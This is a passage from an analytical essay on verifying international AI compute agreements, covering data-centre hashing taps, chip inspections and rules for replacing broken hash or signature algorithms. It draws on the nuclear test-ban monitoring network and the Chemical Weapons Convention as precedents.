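If the technology isn't ready, states could give each other more physical access instead. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describes this choice for the simplest task, tracking where AI chips are. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone.) Inspectors could use existing equipment and start almost immediately, visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Chips that report their own location would make the visits unnecessary, but a well-funded attacker could extract a chip's private key and report a false location.

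*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) covers the harder task of checking what the chips compute. It concludes that states couldn't verify such rules today but could after about five years of serious effort, without any speculative advance. One version of the plan needs narrow-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have inspected, where they can run tests without exposing secrets. Access to this separate site also replaces some advanced technology, since inspecting one building is easier than perfecting every chip.

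The two reports differ less than their timetables suggest. Inspectors can count chips just by visiting a site, but they can't tell by looking at a rack of servers whether it is running a permitted model or a forbidden one. Checking compliance with rules about computations therefore still requires hashes and some way to examine the data behind them.

Physical access can replace some cryptographic tools completely. An inspector who has watched a tap since its installation doesn't need a signature to know where its hashes came from. She could copy the day's root onto paper, as 64 letters and digits, and carry it home. No one could use a mathematical discovery to forge the paper, although someone could bribe her. Physical access can't replace the hash function, because the only other way to fix the contents of several petabytes of traffic is to take a copy, which no prover would allow.

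Access can also expose secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which a state that reveals enough to prove its compliance may make itself less safe. An inspector in a data centre may learn about its layout, suppliers and defences. Cankaya's design still needs guards and regular inspections, but only to confirm that the wiring and optical parts match what both sides agreed.

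### Missing plans for replacement

The draft by Cankaya and colleagues specifies neither a hybrid of two algorithms nor a procedure for replacing one that fails, and its main text doesn't name a hash function. It does cite a survey which notes that some proof systems resist quantum computers, and it allows new software for examining old evidence.

Baker and colleagues come closest to offering a replacement plan. For each part of a verification system, from software to hardware, they list ways to respond to a newly discovered flaw. Engineers could patch the software, cancel stolen keys, stop using the vulnerable hardware or fall back on methods that need no hardware. These are sensible responses to a bug or a theft, but cancelling a key doesn't help if the signature algorithm itself has failed, because an attacker can forge signatures under the new key as well.

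Such a plan may still exist, since the field is young and much of its work circulates in drafts and blog posts. The omission is understandable, because researchers worry mainly about dishonest chips, hidden data centres and secret messages, which are all more pressing than a collision in SHA-256, and they tend to treat the hash function as the one component that won't break.

That bet is reasonable for a few years but riskier for an agreement meant to last decades. A second hash function would add little to the cost of a tap that engineers are still designing. Once thousands of taps with fixed logic are in place, adding the second function would mean reopening every data centre to the other side's engineers.

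## Changing algorithms by agreement between rival states

Google changed Chrome's key exchange with an update that most users never noticed, but changing the algorithm in taps in a rival's data centres would require each state to let new equipment into its own buildings. Each state would also have reason to suspect an algorithm that the other recommended. For example, the US standards agency NIST standardised Dual EC, a random-number generator with a suspected back door.

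Software companies also want to hear about attacks early, and researchers usually tell them. But a state that finds an attack on the agreement's hash function may prefer to keep it secret and use it to cheat. This is risky if both states are monitored, because the rival may find the same attack. An AI model broke HAWK for about $100,000, so no state can count on being the only one that knows. The risk may encourage some disclosure, but an agreement can't depend on it.

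### How the test-ban network changed its signatures

The closest precedent is the International Monitoring System, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions. It has 307 certified facilities of 337 planned (Pérez Campos, 2025, *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System*). Stations sign their data so that every country can detect tampering.

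In 1999 the network adopted DSA, an older signature algorithm, with SHA-1 and keys of up to 1,024 bits. Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues explain in *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software* that SHA-1 later became less secure and the keys became too short. The network's staff therefore proposed moving in stages to ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme, and presented the plan to the member states' working group on verification at its 34th session. That session took place in February and March 2010 (G-77, 2010), five years after the first serious attack on SHA-1.

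Engineers were still converting stations in 2018, including some in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine. Others may have changed earlier, since Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) already lists ECDSA with SHA-2 as the signing method. Some stations therefore changed eight years after the proposal, and neither document gives a date for the last station's conversion. A quantum computer could break ECDSA too, so the network will have to change again.

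Neither document blames the delay on obstruction by any state. The stations' signing devices supported ECDSA but needed new software. In 2017 the manufacturer announced that it would stop making them, so engineers also had to support a different device. (It cost €56, while the old one cost more than €1,000.)

Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe how a similar network chose its algorithm. They don't name the organisation, but its dates, sensors and use of DSA fit the test-ban network. Several governments preferred DSA because it could only sign, whereas RSA could also encrypt, and they didn't want an organisation that represented them to spread encryption technology around the world. The designers briefly considered combining DSA with another scheme, but dropped the idea, partly because they expected trouble from mixing algorithms.

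They also reserved exactly 40 bytes for the signature in each block of streamed data. That was enough for DSA, but an ECDSA signature on a 256-bit curve takes 64 bytes and an ML-DSA-44 signature takes 2,420. If an AI agreement fixed its formats this tightly, the parties would have to renegotiate them before they could replace an algorithm.

The plan for replacing keys was unfinished when Crawford and Chadwick wrote. A station would use its old key to sign the request for a new one, and several authorised people would have to approve it. If a station couldn't store both keys, its data would be suspended until approval arrived. This works for routine changes, but after a break a forger could also sign such a request, and only the people checking it could stop them.

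The test-ban network can tolerate some suspended data because its stations overlap. Its data centre doesn't use data with a failed signature to detect events, according to Sandia National Laboratories, but analysts also compare each station's signals with the rest of the network. Stations abroad could still detect a test by a host country that sabotaged its own signatures. They can't record what an AI data centre computes, so an AI agreement would need another source of evidence while data was suspended.

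The International Atomic Energy Agency also relies on authenticated seals and cameras, which it leaves at nuclear sites between inspections. Its inspectors can replace a device by hand when they return. If an AI agreement included regular inspections, inspectors could likewise use them to install a new algorithm.

### What to settle before a break

States will find it easier to agree on rules for changing algorithms before either knows which state a break will favour. The rules suggested here are inferences from how the algorithms work.

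The most useful rule would define what counts as proof of a break. For a hash function, the proof is two different files with the same hash, which anyone can check in seconds. For a signature scheme, a neutral party could generate a key pair, destroy the secret key and choose a random message. A state that claims to have broken the scheme would have to produce a valid signature on that message. For a KEM, it would have to recover the shared secret from a fresh ciphertext. None of these tests requires a state to reveal its method, and a state making a false claim would fail them.

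But waiting for proof can take too long. With SHA-1, it would have taken 12 years. The agreement therefore also needs a trigger for a slower, scheduled replacement, which could begin once published research estimates that an attack would take fewer than 2^100 steps. A warning without evidence should not trigger either kind of replacement. The NSA's notice of December 2026 didn't name the affected systems, and a rival government would have had no way to tell whether such a notice was sincere.

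Any reserve algorithm has to be in the equipment already, because the taps have fixed logic. It should also be running, so that both sides know it works.

The agreement could treat the old algorithm as NIST treats DSA, which its current standard keeps only for verifying existing signatures. Nobody would be allowed to make new signatures with the broken algorithm after a set date. Old signatures would still count if independent evidence showed that they were made before the break.

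The two sides need extra monitoring until the replacement algorithm is in place. If the hash function is broken, a recorder could copy a random 1% of the traffic onto drives that stay in the building under both sides' seals. For the 200,000-chip cluster in the previous section, that is about 69 terabytes a day, or three large hard drives. A prover who later showed inspectors harmless packets in place of forbidden ones would risk contradicting the sealed copy. The method doesn't depend on any hash function, though it does require guards.

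### Who decides

If every change needs unanimous consent, neither side can impose a suspicious algorithm on the other. But a state that benefits from a break can keep the broken algorithm in use by refusing to agree.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* has a faster procedure for administrative and technical changes to its annexes than for ordinary amendments. The head of the convention's organisation evaluates a proposal within 60 days, and the organisation's Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. If the Council recommends adoption and no member objects in the next 90 days, the change is approved, so a member can't block it by doing nothing. The change takes effect 180 days after the members are notified, unless the Council recommends a different period. The whole process takes about a year. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference, a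 majority of all members with no votes against, and ratification by every member that voted for it.

If any member objects to a technical change, the decision goes to the next session of the full conference. If the members cannot reach consensus there, the convention allows two thirds of those voting to decide. In an agreement between two states, two thirds means both, so the procedure would prevent an inattentive state from delaying a change, but a determined state could still do so.

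A *technical commission* with, for example, two experts from each side and a neutral fifth could break the deadlock. The two states would probably fight over the fifth member. They would fight less if the commission only checked whether a demonstration had succeeded, which mostly means running a program. The slower trigger requires more judgement, because experts often disagree about the resources needed for an attack that nobody has carried out.

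The agreement could instead give each side a *right to add* an algorithm without removing the other's. If one state trusts only SHA-256 and its rival trusts only a national hash function, the taps can compute both. A cheating prover then needs collisions in both functions, so even an added function with a back door can't make the commitments easier to change. Such a function could reveal part of the traffic, but the Halevi-Micali method prevents that.

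| Rule | A party that stalls | A party that raises false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous consent | Can keep a broken algorithm in use indefinitely | Does little harm, because the other side can refuse |
| Technical commission | Can delay appointments and installation | Fails the demonstration, but may start disputes about costs |
| Right to add | Can delay only the installation | Can make the other side install algorithms it doesn't need |

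A limit of two algorithms per side would limit the nuisance in the last row. Stalling over installation is harder to prevent, because putting a circuit into a tap requires physical access, which a rule cannot guarantee. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that nuclear inspectors already presume such a refusal indicates a substantive violation. A state that kept engineers out after a fixed deadline would then be in breach, whatever reason it gave.

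For hash functions, the right to add seems the best of the three, because neither state has to trust the other's choice. It also works for signatures, as long as the added scheme leaves no room for hidden messages. It does not suit proof systems, because the verifier could choose one that leaks the prover's secrets. Both states should have to agree to any change of proof system and to the removal of any algorithm.

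### What a mismatch means

If inspectors ask for a megabyte of stored traffic and its hash doesn't match the one from the tap, the prover may have swapped the data, or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit. The software that checks the evidence can also make mistakes. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling these causes apart the attribution problem. Cheating becomes less risky if states can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if they treat every malfunction as cheating.

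Cankaya assumes that a state won't cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for being caught, exceeds the expected gain. Excuses weaken this deterrent. If inspectors detect half of all violations but the state can explain away nine tenths of those, each violation has a 5% chance of being punished.

He proposes that the two sides first test the system to learn which false alarms are typical. They would then agree on a series of increasingly intrusive disclosures and investigations that must end by attributing the mismatch to error or to malice. He doesn't specify the steps and asks readers what they should be. His examples of what could cause a mismatch don't include a broken algorithm.

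A broken hash function wouldn't normally cause a mismatch, because an attacker would use it to make false data match. So a prover caught with a mismatch can't credibly blame a collision attack. A broken signature scheme is a better excuse, because a verifier who could forge the tap's signature might insert a false hash to frame the prover. The two sides can settle whether this happened by comparing their countersigned daily summaries.

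Two hash functions make the diagnosis easier:

| SHA-256 | SHA3-256 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | The traffic is genuine |
| Fails | Fails | Someone or something changed the traffic |
| Matches | Fails | An attack on SHA-256, or a fault in the SHA3-256 circuit or record |
| Fails | Matches | An attack on SHA3-256, or a fault in the SHA-256 circuit or record |

In the last two cases, investigators can compare the recorded hash with the recomputed one. The two differ in only one of their 256 bits if a single bit flipped in the record, and in about half of them if the traffic was different.

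A graded investigation based on these facts might follow the steps below, which are inferred from Cankaya's design. The earlier steps reveal less than the later ones.

1. The prover supplies a second stored copy of the traffic, and the closed environment hashes it again.
2. If that fails, a computer flips each bit of the megabyte in turn and looks for a match. There are eight million bits to try, which takes a little over two hours at one gigabyte per second. A match shows that the prover's copy differed from the real traffic by only one bit.
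3. The verifier draws a larger sample from the same tap and the same day. A faulty tap would probably spoil many records, while a careful cheat would spoil only a few.
4. Engineers from both sides remove the tap and test it.
5. If none of this explains the mismatch, the prover has to let inspectors question its staff and examine the servers involved. If it refuses, the agreement treats the mismatch as a violation.

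The prover's reports of faults would also be more credible if it made them before the verifier chose a sample. It receives a copy of every hash from the tap, so it can check its stored traffic against these hashes within minutes and report any mismatch the same day. The agreement would still need to limit such reports, because otherwise a cheating prover could declare a fault whenever it had something to hide.

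### One break under two regimes

Suppose researchers publish a practical collision attack on SHA-256 on 1 March 2031. Two states have 5,000 taps in their data centres and follow the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable for changes. One state proposes a change the same day, and nobody objects. Once the change takes legal effect, engineers need a year to build and inspect new taps, and joint crews can then replace 100 a week. The numbers of taps and the engineering times are made up.

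| Date | Taps that use only SHA-256 | Taps that use SHA-256 and SHA3-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2031 | New records are no longer reliable | SHA3-256 still protects every record |
| 30 May 2031 | The council recommends SHA3-256 | The council recommends a replacement for SHA-256 |
| 28 August 2031 | The period for objections ends | The period for objections ends |
| 24 February 2032 | The change takes legal effect | The change takes legal effect |
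| February 2033 | The new taps are ready | The new taps are ready |
| February 2034 | Verifiers refuse records that use only SHA-256 | Two sound functions protect new records again |

The replacement takes almost three years under both regimes. In the first, a prover can exploit the attack throughout that time, and its best strategy is to stall. If it objects in August 2031 and the full conference meets that November, it gains about three months. It could gain another year by limiting the crews to 50 taps a week. In the second regime, stalling gains the prover nothing unless someone also breaks SHA3-256 before the crews finish.

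The difference is larger if one state discovered the attack in 2028 and kept it secret. With only SHA-256, that state could have cheated for six years, and no decision rule would have helped during the first three because nobody else knew about the attack. The attack alone would not have let it cheat if both functions had been in use.

The states could also install SHA3-256 as a reserve and switch it on after the break. If crews could activate 500 taps a week, the switch would take ten weeks instead of almost three years, provided the agreement had authorised it in advance. But an idle reserve offers no protection against a secret attack, and it needs the same circuit as an active one. Since running that circuit would barely add to each tap's output, there is little reason to leave it switched off.
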